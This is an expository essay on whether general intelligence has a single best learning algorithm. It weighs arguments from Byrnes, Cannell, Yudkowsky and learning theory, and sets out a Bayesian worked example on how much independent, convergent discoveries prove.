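# Is there one best algorithm for general intelligence? How to judge the evidence from convergence

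## The claim that general intelligence has one best algorithm

Researchers disagree about how many workable ways there are to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can learn and reason across about as wide a range of subjects as a person can. Some think the possible designs are so numerous and varied that all human minds together make up a tiny fraction of them. Others think that learning, planning and inventing amount to a problem with one natural practical solution, that the brain evolved to use it, and that engineers will end up with something close to it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works mainly on the brain, named the two camps "Giant Universe" and "Unique Solution" in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022).

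An algorithm is a procedure exact enough for a machine to follow, like long division. General intelligence has no definition that exact. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophical paper, treats it as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and denies that it is a unified capacity. This definition is good enough for this dispute because it leaves open what produces the ability. A single algorithm might well produce skills that are superb in some areas and poor in others.

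### A very large space of minds

*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) traces the idea of a space of possible minds to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman, and proves that the space is infinite if every mind is software. AI safety researchers usually mean Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the idea, from *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008).

Yudkowsky draws a map of possible minds on which all humans sit in a tiny dot, because a species that reproduces sexually cannot vary very much. Around the dot are smarter minds that people would still recognise as people, and then whatever those minds might grow into. The rest of the map is everything else, including most possible AIs. Yudkowsky writes that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a human resembles a petunia, since the human and the petunia at least inherited some of the same molecular machinery from a common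 ancestor. We can safely assume that a human stranger feels anger, can see and hear, and speaks a language, but we can't assume any of this about an arbitrary machine. These examples come from *Mind design space*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument has taken place.

Some arithmetic supports the map. Even if we consider only minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer, a trillion bits allow two to the trillionth power different specifications. Each is a chance for a statement about "all minds" to be false and for a statement about "at least one mind" to be true.

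This argument counts every description equally, no matter how hard the design is to find or how much computing it would need before it learned anything. It holds up as a warning against announcing what every possible mind must do, which is how Yudkowsky offers it, but it is a much weaker guide to what engineers will build. A commenter called stcredzero raised this problem when MinibearRex (2012) reposted the essay for discussion under the heading *The Design Space of Minds in General*. The commenter granted that the possible AIs may be boundless, but asked about those that people could practically discover in the near term.

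### One natural solution

Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and has blogged about brains and AI since 2010, is the most forthright defender of the unique-solution view. According to Byrnes, Cannell coined "universal learning machine" in 2015 for the idea that the brain has one powerful, versatile algorithm, which learns language, physics and social life over a lifetime. The rival idea, evolved modularity, holds that the brain is an assortment of separate innate abilities, each with its own evolved procedure. Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus have defended this view.

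In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Cannell extended the claim from brains to machines. Cannell argues that evolution found variants of the same general learning architecture several times in distant lineages, and that AI research has since been adopting the brain's principles, sometimes deliberately and sometimes by accident. The resulting AI, Cannell concludes, will be "familiar and anthropomorphic". Cannell also holds that brains already compute about as efficiently as physics allows, which would leave later designs little room to differ.

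The 2022 claim depends on something like the 2015 claim, because if the brain is a collection of special-purpose devices, there is no single brain algorithm for AI to converge on. But the 2022 claim also needs separate support, because the brain could run a single learning algorithm even if several quite different ones would have worked just as well.

Michael Nielsen reviews the evidence from the brain in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. One argument is based on the size of the genome. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at roughly 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. Nielsen guesses that half of those bits concern the brain, which leaves 125 million, about as much information as 30 copies of the King James Bible. A coarse description of all the connections in an adult brain would take about 70 quadrillion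 bits, half a billion times as many. The genes therefore cannot specify each connection and must instead specify a general plan, with the rest determined by growth and learning.

The argument shows that the genome can't specify all of the brain's wiring. But it doesn't narrow the possibilities to a single algorithm, since 125 million bits leave room for many special-purpose mechanisms.

Nielsen also cites an experiment on newborn ferrets, which a team led by Mriganka Sur reported in *Nature* in 2000. The team rerouted signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. The auditory cortex then developed orientation columns, small slabs of neurons that each respond to visual stimuli at a particular angle. Their layout was messier than in a normal visual cortex but clearly similar. The ferrets could also learn to respond differently to lights flashing from different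 directions. Nielsen counts this as limited support, because the tests measured only very crude vision. The experiment also suggests only that two regions of the ferret cortex learn in a similar way. It has no bearing on whether a learner of another design could do the same job.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, held the opposing view that intelligence comes from a large society of simple and very different processes. "The trick is that there is no trick," Minsky wrote, and pointed to the hundreds of brain regions with different architectures. Nielsen replies that different structures can still arise from common principles, as the motions of comets and planets both follow from gravity. Nielsen leans towards believing that a simple algorithm exists, mainly because optimism is good for research, but doubts that anyone will ever write one in a thousand lines of code.

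According to Byrnes, the cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly run large-scale learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small components that the genome specifies one by one. So even Byrnes, who supports the unique-solution view, does not think that one algorithm accounts for the whole brain.

### Learning algorithms and trained models

Much of the disagreement depends on what is supposed to be unique, and explaining why requires some background on neural networks. A neural network is a program built from many simple connected units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs.

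Suppose a network has two weights in a row, 2 and 3. An input of 1 is multiplied by the first weight to give 2, then by the second to give an output of 6. The right answer is 5, so the output is too high by 1. Gradient descent shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and shifts it further the more it affects the error. Backpropagation calculates those effects by working backwards from the output. A small change in the second weight changes the output by twice as much, because that weight multiplies an incoming value of 2. A small change in the first weight changes the output by three times as much, because its result is then multiplied by 3. With a step size of 0.01, the second weight drops from 3 to 2.98 and the first from 2 to 1.97, which lowers the output to about 5.87. Training a large network repeats this process for billions of weights over many examples.

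The procedure in that paragraph is a learning algorithm. It produces a trained model, which consists of the final weights and the behaviour they generate. One learning algorithm can produce very different models. For example, the same algorithm can produce a model that plays chess when trained on records of chess games and a model that writes French when trained on French newspapers. Each input to a trained model produces a pattern of activity across the network's units, and this pattern is the network's representation of the input. Brains have representations in the same sense.

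Often nobody can supply right answers to train on. In reinforcement learning, the learner instead acts, receives a score, and gradually comes to act in ways that score higher. The rule that assigns the scores is called the reward function. Byrnes suggests that innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating sweet things, play roughly this role in animals. In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes points out that the name "reinforcement learning" can mislead, because it describes a kind of problem rather than a method for solving it. Two systems that both do reinforcement learning might have nothing else in common, so finding it in a brain and in a machine is not enough to show that both use the same algorithm.

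Byrnes leans towards the unique-solution view for learning algorithms, with somewhat less confidence than Cannell, and towards the giant universe for trained models. Byrnes warns that people who leave out this distinction easily talk past each other. Yudkowsky's map shows whole minds, including whatever they have come to know and want, while Byrnes's version of the unique-solution view concerns only the procedure that produces them. Cannell goes further than Byrnes and expects trained models to be familiar too, because they will learn from human language and culture.

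Byrnes has a second way to reconcile the camps, which also answers the question from 2012. He takes the giant-universe view to be about all possible algorithms and the unique-solution view to be only about practical ones. Nobody disputes that very impractical routes to general intelligence exist, such as rerunning the whole of animal evolution or running a computable approximation of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. Both might work in principle, but that is consistent with the claim that only one algorithm will reach general intelligence on hardware that people can afford.

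In an exchange on LessWrong, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that it would be highly surprising if several essentially different algorithms could achieve general intelligence. The comment built on a remark by the mathematician Daniel Murfet that AI development looks like a choice among many paths before the results are in, but in hindsight everything that worked looks like a minor variant of a single thing. Another participant estimated that there are one to three such algorithms, closer to one, for ordinary computers, but thought that reversible computers, which would give off far less waste heat, might allow many more. Gietelink Oldenziel offered to bet against that, arguing that new hardware would not change the algorithm much and that a decade of deep learning had shown that the details of a network's architecture matter little compared with data and computing power.

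Gietelink Oldenziel admitted that the claim depends heavily on what "essentially different" means. With a loose or strict enough definition, we could count all learners as variants of one algorithm or each learner as a different algorithm. Hindsight can also mislead us, because if a field puts nearly all its money into one method, nearly all its successes will use that method.

Supporters of the unique-solution view also disagree about what the solution is, though this doesn't rule out that there is one. Gietelink Oldenziel thinks it is reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In 2022, Cannell thought the transformers of the time were unlikely to scale to general intelligence, and expected a network with more feedback loops instead. Byrnes sees a wider gap than Cannell does between the brain's algorithms and those of deep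 learning.

### The evidence from convergence, and why it matters

Because nobody can survey every possible learning algorithm, the case for a single best one rests largely on convergence, where separate starting points lead to similar solutions. People have independently invented some algorithms more than once. The standard example is the Fast Fourier Transform, a quick way of breaking a signal into its component frequencies. Distantly related animals seem to have evolved similar brain circuits for learning. When engineers train neural networks on images or text, the networks develop internal representations that resemble those neuroscientists record in the cortex.

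Whether there is one best algorithm affects how early anyone can start work on alignment, which Cannell defines as the degree to which one agent steers the world in the direction that other agents would steer it, if they could. If practical general intelligence has one learning algorithm, researchers can study it now, in brains and in small networks, and expect a fair amount of what they learn to hold for systems that don't exist yet. Cannell's own proposal depends on this. It is to raise small AI agents in simulated worlds, without letting them know the worlds are simulated, and see which designs turn out altruistic before anyone scales them up. If general intelligence could instead come from a vast range of designs, experimenters would learn from a good result about the design they had tested, but perhaps not much about its successor.

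Even a proof that general intelligence has one best algorithm would not settle whether learners that share it also represent the world in the same way or want the same things. Cannell expects learners to be largely alike in their algorithms, representations and desires. Byrnes disagrees about desires, arguing that one brain-like algorithm with a thousand different reward functions could produce a thousand wildly different sets of desires.

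## Stating the claim so that evidence can bear on it

"Same algorithm" and "best" can each mean several things, so two people can agree on every fact about brains and computers and still disagree about whether general intelligence has one best algorithm. Anyone who doesn't define both terms before seeing the evidence can make almost any finding fit what they already believed.

### What counts as the same algorithm

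The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level is the problem the system solves, or which outputs go with which inputs. The algorithmic level is the procedure for producing those outputs from the inputs. The implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, gives three examples of implementation: Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC, and a person sorting index cards by hand.

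Suppose a clerk has to put a stack of numbered cards in order. With mergesort, the clerk keeps halving the piles until each holds one card, then combines them in pairs, always taking the lower of the two top cards. With quicksort, the clerk picks one card, puts all the lower cards on its left and all the higher ones on its right, and repeats this within each pile. Both procedures produce the same ordered stack, so they match at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. A clerk and a laptop that both use mergesort share an algorithm but not an implementation.

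The unique-solution view is nearly true by definition at the computational level, because all generally intelligent systems can achieve a wide range of goals and so solve roughly the same problem. It is false at the implementation level, since brains are made of cells and computers of silicon. The dispute is therefore about the algorithmic level, which lies between these two.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. A rule for strengthening a synapse, for example, is both a step in a learning procedure and a physical fact about cells. The paper also notes that Allen Newell and John Anderson each wanted to separate an algorithm from the architecture it runs on. If we accept that separation, two networks that both learn by gradient descent can share a learning algorithm even if their wiring is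 very different.

No formal definition will settle such cases. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise rule can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger. Starting from 48 and 18, this gives 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. Modern textbooks divide and keep the remainder instead. This gives 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, and stops there because 6 divides 12 exactly. The second version takes fewer steps but requires division, which some children who can subtract haven't yet learned, and most mathematicians still call both versions "the Euclidean algorithm".

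Small changes can also add up. A common refinement of quicksort is to look at three cards and split the stack around the middle one. Looking at five or seven cards instead hardly seems to make a new algorithm. But if the number grows until the clerk must find the middle card of the entire stack, that first step is about as much work as sorting, and few people would still call the procedure quicksort. This is a problem for anyone who says that all practical learners use one algorithm "up to minor variants", because a long enough chain of minor variants could connect two learners that have little in common.

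Blass and colleagues conclude that any useful notion of when two algorithms are the same depends on the purpose. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* also treats this as a subjective decision.

The purpose here is to work out how much researchers can learn about future AI from the brains and networks they can study now. A sensible test of whether two learners use the same algorithm is therefore whether findings about one learner's procedure carry over to the other. For example, a version of quicksort that always picks the first card as its pivot makes 499,500 comparisons on a thousand cards that are already in order, while mergesort never needs more than 9,000 to sort a thousand cards. Someone who studied only mergesort would badly underestimate how slow quicksort can get. The two can be treated as the same algorithm if only the sorted result matters, but not if the slowest cases matter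 too.

### Best over which tasks

No learner can be best at every conceivable task. If each of three kinds of mushroom is either edible or poisonous, there are eight possible worlds. Suppose a learner finds out that the first two kinds are edible and has to guess about the third. Two worlds fit what it has seen, one where the third kind is edible and one where it is poisonous. Whether the learner expects the pattern to continue or to break, it is right in exactly one of them. The same is true whatever the first two kinds turn out to be, so every learner scores 50% on the third kind when averaged over all eight worlds.

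David Wolpert proved this in 1996 for all problems of sorting examples into two classes. His result is one of several "no free lunch" theorems. According to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), people often use the theorem to argue that no general-purpose learning algorithm exists and that researchers should concentrate on specific domains.

The argument fails because it gives equal weight to every possible world, much as Yudkowsky's trillion-bit calculation gives equal weight to every possible mind. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data are nothing like a random draw from all possible data. They measure the difference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Almost all strings have no pattern that would let a much shorter program produce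 them. Fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits, but real datasets can be compressed a great deal.

Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, even on kinds of data they weren't designed for. They rearranged tables of data, including records of airline delays and clicks on web pages, into images and trained computer vision networks on them. The networks still learned well enough for the team to prove guarantees about their accuracy on new cases. GPT-3, a language model, favoured number sequences that short formulas could generate, and so did untrained language models with random weights.

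So a single learner can work in many domains, as the unique-solution view requires. But vision networks and language models both favour simplicity, despite having quite different architectures. Any good learner may need this preference, in which case it isn't evidence for a particular one. The theorems require a claim about the "best" learner to specify a range of tasks, and the natural choice is the tasks that arise in our world.

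### Best with unlimited computing

With unlimited computing power, one method of prediction would be close to the single best. Ray Solomonoff described it in the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit program. It then predicts whatever the weighted majority of programs predicts. For any sequence of bits that some program can generate, the number of wrong predictions stays below a limit proportional to the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

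The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which theorists call the reference machine. The choice of language hardly matters for prediction, because a translator of fixed length can turn a program in one language into a program in another. Changing the language therefore changes the number of errors only by a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that the choice matters only for short sequences, and that we can lengthen a short sequence by putting everything we already know in front of it.

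Solomonoff's method is uncomputable, meaning no program can carry it out exactly. It is an ideal that very different algorithms might approximate.

The ideal fails once a learner has to act as well as predict. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, uses Solomonoff's weighting to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI's performance depends drastically on the reference machine. For any policy that a computer could follow, however foolish, they build a reference machine that gives a very high weight to a world where any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as the policy brings in some reward, AIXI sticks to it and so never finds out that the penalty isn't real.

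In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. With a bad enough reference machine, AIXI gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Shane Legg and Hutter had earlier proposed measuring intelligence by the reward an agent earns across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Leike and Hutter also show that, with some reference machine, an agent that does nothing gets close to the highest possible score on this measure.

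Prediction avoids this problem because the next piece of data arrives whether or not the learner expected it, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Extra exploration helps an agent, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions a method called Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, favoring likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter warn that to meet the standard they think exploration can meet, the agent must take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

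Their reference machines are contrived, and they call them unnatural themselves, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. General intelligence involves acting, so mathematics alone doesn't determine a best general agent, even with unlimited computing. Anyone who claims there is a best agent has to say which environments it is best in.

### Best up to a constant factor

Real learners have limited computing power, so we also need to decide how much slower a rival algorithm can be and still count. If we ignored constant factors, as computer scientists often do when they compare algorithms, the unique-solution view would be trivially true.

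Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, can solve any problem whose answers are easy to check. It runs every possible program at once and checks each output. Each program gets a share of the computing time that halves with every extra bit of its length. If a program L bits long solves the problem, Levin's search solves it in at most 2^L times as long, counting the time to check the answer. So the search is as fast as the best possible program, up to a factor that doesn't depend on the size of the problem. But for a program of only 100 bits, that factor is about 10^30. If the program took one second, the search could take almost three trillion times the age of the universe.

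*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) reduced the factor to 5. Its algorithm searches all possible proofs for ones showing that a program solves the problem within a certain time bound. It spends most of its time running the fastest program it has found so far. It also needs a fixed start-up time, which roughly doubles with every bit in the length of the proof. Hutter calls such constants "tremendous." He also says that the result doesn't help with poorly specified problems, and "be generally intelligent" is a poorly specified problem.

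Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest algorithm. For any program that solves such a problem, another program is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. Hutter's algorithm avoids this difficulty by considering only programs that come with a proof. Nobody has shown whether general intelligence is a problem of Blum's kind, so we can't assume that a fastest learner exists.

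An algorithm can also be the best in theory but useless in practice. Hutter's example is a method for multiplying matrices that is faster than the ordinary one when the matrices are large enough. Its constant factor was so large, though, that the ordinary method was faster at every size people used.

For forecasting AI, the sensible limit on how much more computing a rival learning algorithm can need depends on what somebody might pay for. If it needed ten times as much as the most efficient algorithm, a rich laboratory could still build it, and there would be two practical algorithms. If it needed 10^30 times as much, forecasters could ignore it. Any line between these is somewhat arbitrary, but a hundredfold is reasonable because cheaper hardware and bigger budgets have closed gaps of that size before. On this reading, the unique-solution view is false if a learner with a substantially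 different procedure could reach general intelligence with less than a hundred times the computing that the most efficient one needs.

### What any general agent must know

One formal result does imply that capable agents must resemble each other. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whatever its training or architecture.

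The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with some probability that we don't know. We ask the agent to choose, with its first move, whether the door will open on at most three of the next ten pulls or on more than three. It succeeds if the outcome it chose occurs. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome, so we can infer roughly whether the probability is above or below three in ten. We can narrow it down by repeating this with different cut-offs.

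The accuracy of the extracted model depends on two things. One is the number of steps n in the longest goals that the agent can handle. The other is its failure rate δ, which means that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of a perfect agent. If an event really has probability P, then the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a probability of one half and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps, 0.075 for 101 steps and 0.024 for 1,001 steps. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can act perfectly even if its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities.

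They also tested the method in a small simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the extracted models still became more accurate at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The original proof assumes the agent can see the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their environment.

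The theorem constrains what an agent knows, but not how it learned it. Two agents with completely different learning algorithms would both have to know how often the door opens. So finding the same knowledge of the world in a brain and an artificial network gives us little reason to conclude that they learn in the same way. The theorem also allows them to store that knowledge in different patterns of activity, just as a printed map and a list of coordinates can describe the same coastline. And as Richens and colleagues say, it doesn't establish that an agent uses its model to plan.

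### The argument from the brain's efficiency

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell sets out the physical argument for thinking that later designs have little room to differ from the brain.

Erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, known as the Landauer limit. Cannell uses this limit to estimate that the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt to send signals reliably, and that its synapses need 0.1 to 1 watt to compute. The whole brain runs on about 10 watts, which would put it within a factor of ten or so of the minimum. Neurons are about a million times slower than computer chips, but Cannell thinks this is efficient too, because a brain that ran at the speed of a chip would give off about 10 megawatts. People can also recognise a complicated scene in 0.1 to 1 second, which is only enough time for a dozen to a hundred steps of processing. Cannell takes this as a sign that the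 cortex uses close to the smallest possible number of steps.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that Cannell's analysis of energy is flawed. Even if Cannell is right, the conclusion is about a machine limited to 10 watts and a radius of 10 centimetres. A data centre has far more power and far better cooling, so a different design may be the most efficient there.

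*My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* raises a more basic objection. Byrnes has no strong opinion on whether the brain is near its physical limits, but asks why a wildly different algorithm couldn't approach the same limits. This seems right. The heat a chip gives off per comparison depends on the chip, and a perfectly efficient chip could run mergesort or quicksort. In Marr's terms, most of Cannell's evidence is about implementation, while the unique-solution view is about algorithms. Cannell also says the analysis doesn't directly address how well the algorithms brains learn suit important tasks.

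The point about the number of steps does concern algorithms, but two different procedures can take the same number of steps. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell calls brains Pareto-efficient, meaning that no design can beat them on one measure without doing worse on another. Many designs can be Pareto-efficient at once. For example, a cheap slow car and an expensive fast car can both be. So this claim also doesn't imply that there is only one way to build a general intelligence.

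Cannell moves from "the brain is efficient" to "only brain-like designs are efficient" by pointing to the success of deep learning, and says that evolution and engineering arrived at similar solutions because they faced similar constraints. This is an argument from convergence, and the physics adds little to it.

### Versions of the claim

People who say that intelligence has one algorithm may mean different things. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen asks only whether a simple algorithm for intelligence exists, and the answer could be yes even if a dozen other algorithms would work too. The table lists six versions of the claim, from weakest to strongest. "Practical" means needing at most a hundred times the resources of the most efficient learner that reaches general intelligence.

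| Version | What it claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge | Any agent that can achieve a wide range of long-term goals has an accurate model of its environment. | A capable agent outside the theorem's assumptions that has no such model |
| One is enough | A single learning algorithm can produce general intelligence. | Signs that general intelligence always needs many special-purpose mechanisms |
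| Shared principles | All practical learners have a few broad features in common, such as adjusting many weights to reduce errors. | A practical learner without those features |
| Unique solution | All practical learners use the same learning algorithm, so findings about one learner's procedure carry over to the others. | A practical learner with a substantially different procedure |
| Shared representations | Practical learners also encode the world in similar patterns of activity. | Equally capable learners that encode the same things in unrelated ways |
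| Shared goals | Practical learners also come to want similar things. | Learners with the same algorithm that end up with very different goals |

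## Working out how much a coincidence proves

Long before anyone built a neural network, people were arguing that a discovery made independently by several people must have been inevitable. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, four astronomers discovered sunspots at about the same time, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both invented the telephone. Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, called such cases "multiples" and had collected more than 260 of them by 1961. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton's hypothesis that all discoveries are potential multiples, so the ones made only once are those that need explaining. Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries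 in Science* (1963) that people had been independently rediscovering this idea for at least a century and a half.

Even when two people independently make the same discovery or invention, that doesn't show that the problem has only one solution. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier both worked out where Neptune was, but that problem had only one right answer. A learning algorithm is more like a steam turbine, which can be designed in more than one way. Gustaf de Laval invented one in 1882 and Charles Parsons another in 1884, but Brian Potter notes in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) that they were of different types. We could count these as the same invention or as two solutions to the same problem.

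Kevin Kelly points out in *Progression of the Inevitable* that to prove an invention was inevitable, we would have to rerun history and get the same result. Since we can't, we have to work out how much the coincidences we know of prove.

### A worked example

Suppose two teams look for a general learning algorithm and come up with the same one. We want to compare the hypothesis that only one practical algorithm exists with the hypothesis that there are twenty, all equally easy to find.

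Say that before hearing about the match, we put the odds of a single algorithm at 1 to 4, or 20%. If there is only one, the teams will probably match, but one of them might settle for something that doesn't really work, so we give a match a probability of 0.9. If there are twenty, whichever one the first team finds, the other team has a 1 in 20 chance of finding it too, or 0.05. The match is therefore 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely if there is only one algorithm. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 4 by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives 18 to 4, or about 82%.

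The starting odds are invented, and someone who started at 1 to 99 would only reach a probability of about 15%. But people who disagree about the starting odds can still agree on the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the match is as evidence.

Going from 20% to 82% on one coincidence is a big jump, and real cases rarely justify it. Before accepting a ratio like 18, we should check four things:

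1. Were the searches independent?
2. Did anyone count the failures and differences as well as the matches?
3. Did a shared constraint, such as the same hardware or the same data, force the match?
4. Is the matching solution the best one, or only the easiest to find?

### Were the searches independent?

If both teams got the idea from the same source, their algorithms would match however many others exist. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they did. If there is only one algorithm, the probability of a match is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. If there are twenty, it is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.62. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 1.5, and the probability that there is only one algorithm ends up at 28% instead of 82%. Even a 10% chance of a shared source cuts the ratio to about 6.

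Inventions that look independent sometimes aren't. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Potter reports that Hancock apparently started only after reverse-engineering a sample of Goodyear's rubber. The transistor is a much better case of independent invention. When Bell Labs went to patent it in 1948, it turned out that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent on a similar idea in 1926. Lilienfeld probably never built a transistor, though, so this is a match between ideas, not working devices.

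Researchers can also influence each other without copying. Merton argues that scientists who work far apart still respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. They may have read the same textbooks and picked up the same opinions about which problems are worth working on.

Wars give us a rough test of what happens when researchers lose contact. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, describes research on the First World War by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger. Citations to papers from the other side fell by 85% relative to their pre-war share, and the two sides' paper titles grew less alike each year until the war ended. Something similar happened in the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years. He asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it, but the mathematicians who had done a lot of work on such problems were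 Soviet.

Much of the agreement between scientists therefore depends on contact. But these examples mostly show separated groups choosing different problems. They are weaker evidence about whether two groups working on the same problem would solve it the same way, which is what the unique-solution view is about.

### Did anyone count the misses?

Ogburn and Thomas were looking for matches, so we can't use their list to estimate how common matches are. Merton conceded that we usually know who made a discovery, but not how many other people worked on the same problem and failed.

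Differences can matter almost as much as matches. In the worked example, two teams end up with different algorithms 10% of the time if there is only one good algorithm and 95% of the time if there are twenty. Each differing pair divides the odds that there is only one by 9.5. One matching pair and two differing pairs would lower the probability of a single good algorithm from 20% to about 5%. If someone looked through twenty pairs and told us only that they had found a match, we would learn very little. At least one match would be almost certain if there were one good algorithm, but if there were twenty, the chance would still be 64%, so this news would multiply the odds by only about 1.6.

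When researchers try to count every discovery, independent discoveries of the same thing are fairly rare. In structural biology, where teams deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database, Hill and Stein found independent discovery for 2.9% of proteins. Clancy gets a similar figure, about 2.5% per project, from a 1966 survey of scientists. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected at most 0.02% of US patents. Clancy calculates that if a discoverer drops an idea, and each year there is a 2–3% chance that someone else has it and publishes it, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody publishes it in the next 20 years.

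Important ideas attract more people. If an idea has a 10% chance of being published each year, the probability that it goes unpublished for 20 years drops to 12%. Potter looked at about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found that 105 had more than one serious attempt or workable description, and 72, or 38% of the total, had more than one success or near-success. These higher rates are probably the better guide to general intelligence, since everyone who works on it can see that it would be important.

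But a high rate of multiples is compatible with a lot of luck. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued this using the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting rare independent events. Suppose many people each have a small chance of making a discovery, and μ of them succeed on average. The probability that exactly k people succeed is then

μ^k e^(−μ) / k!

If μ is 1, there is a 37% chance that nobody makes the discovery, a 37% chance that one person does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. Of the discoveries that someone makes, 42% are multiples. A historian who saw only the discoveries that someone made might well conclude that discovery is inevitable, even though more than a third of the possible discoveries never happened.

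According to the summary of a 1978 paper in Simonton's *Select Publication Abstracts*, this formula accounts for almost all the variation in the counts collected by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. Simonton calls the missed discoveries "nulltons" and estimates their probability at over one third. A later analysis of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors gave the most support to chance, followed by the theory that discoveries come from the spirit of the age, and then by individual genius.

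Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, dispute the Poisson fit. In four datasets, including Merton's and one of Simonton's, they found more discoveries with many discoverers than the formula predicts. They conclude that multiples aren't independent events, though they still think breakthroughs are inevitable under the right historical conditions. I would be wary of inferring inevitability, because when some problems attract many researchers and others attract none, more discoveries can go unmade than if the same number of successes were spread evenly.

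Their method also has trouble establishing that discoveries were independent. It counts papers as multiples when each displaces the same earlier paper, meaning that later authors cite the new paper instead of the old one. One of their cases is the double helix, where Watson and Crick's paper and Franklin and Gosling's both displaced an incorrect model by Pauling and Corey. But Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data, so the two searches were not independent.

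### Did a shared constraint force the match?

Two teams can match without sharing any ideas if they have to work with the same materials. Potter suggests that inventors converge on similar solutions partly because they draw on the same pool of technologies. Suppose both teams in the worked example use the same kind of chip, and only one of the twenty algorithms runs well on it. They will then match about 90% of the time whether there is one practical algorithm or twenty, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the match is not evidence for either. Shared data can have the same effect. Two networks trained on the same photographs may pick out the same features because those features are in the photographs.

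How much this matters depends on how long the constraint will last. Physics limits speed and energy for every practical learner, so a match produced by those limits still supports the unique-solution view. If a match comes from the chips of one decade, it supports only a forecast about that decade. This is one reason a match between a brain and an artificial network could be stronger evidence than a match between two networks that run on the same hardware.

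### Is it the best solution or the easiest to find?

Now suppose there are twenty practical algorithms, but one is so much easier to find than the rest that each team has a 90% chance of finding it. Even if the teams are independent, both will find it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 0.9 / 0.81, or 1.1, so the match raises our estimate from 20% to only 22%. Some of the other nineteen algorithms may be better than the one both teams found.

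People sometimes converge on an idea because it is easy to think of. Ogburn and Thomas's list includes the theory that organisms inherit characteristics their parents acquired, which they credit to both Erasmus Darwin and Lamarck. It also includes Goethe and Lorenz Oken's theory that the skull is made of modified vertebrae. Biologists later abandoned both theories.

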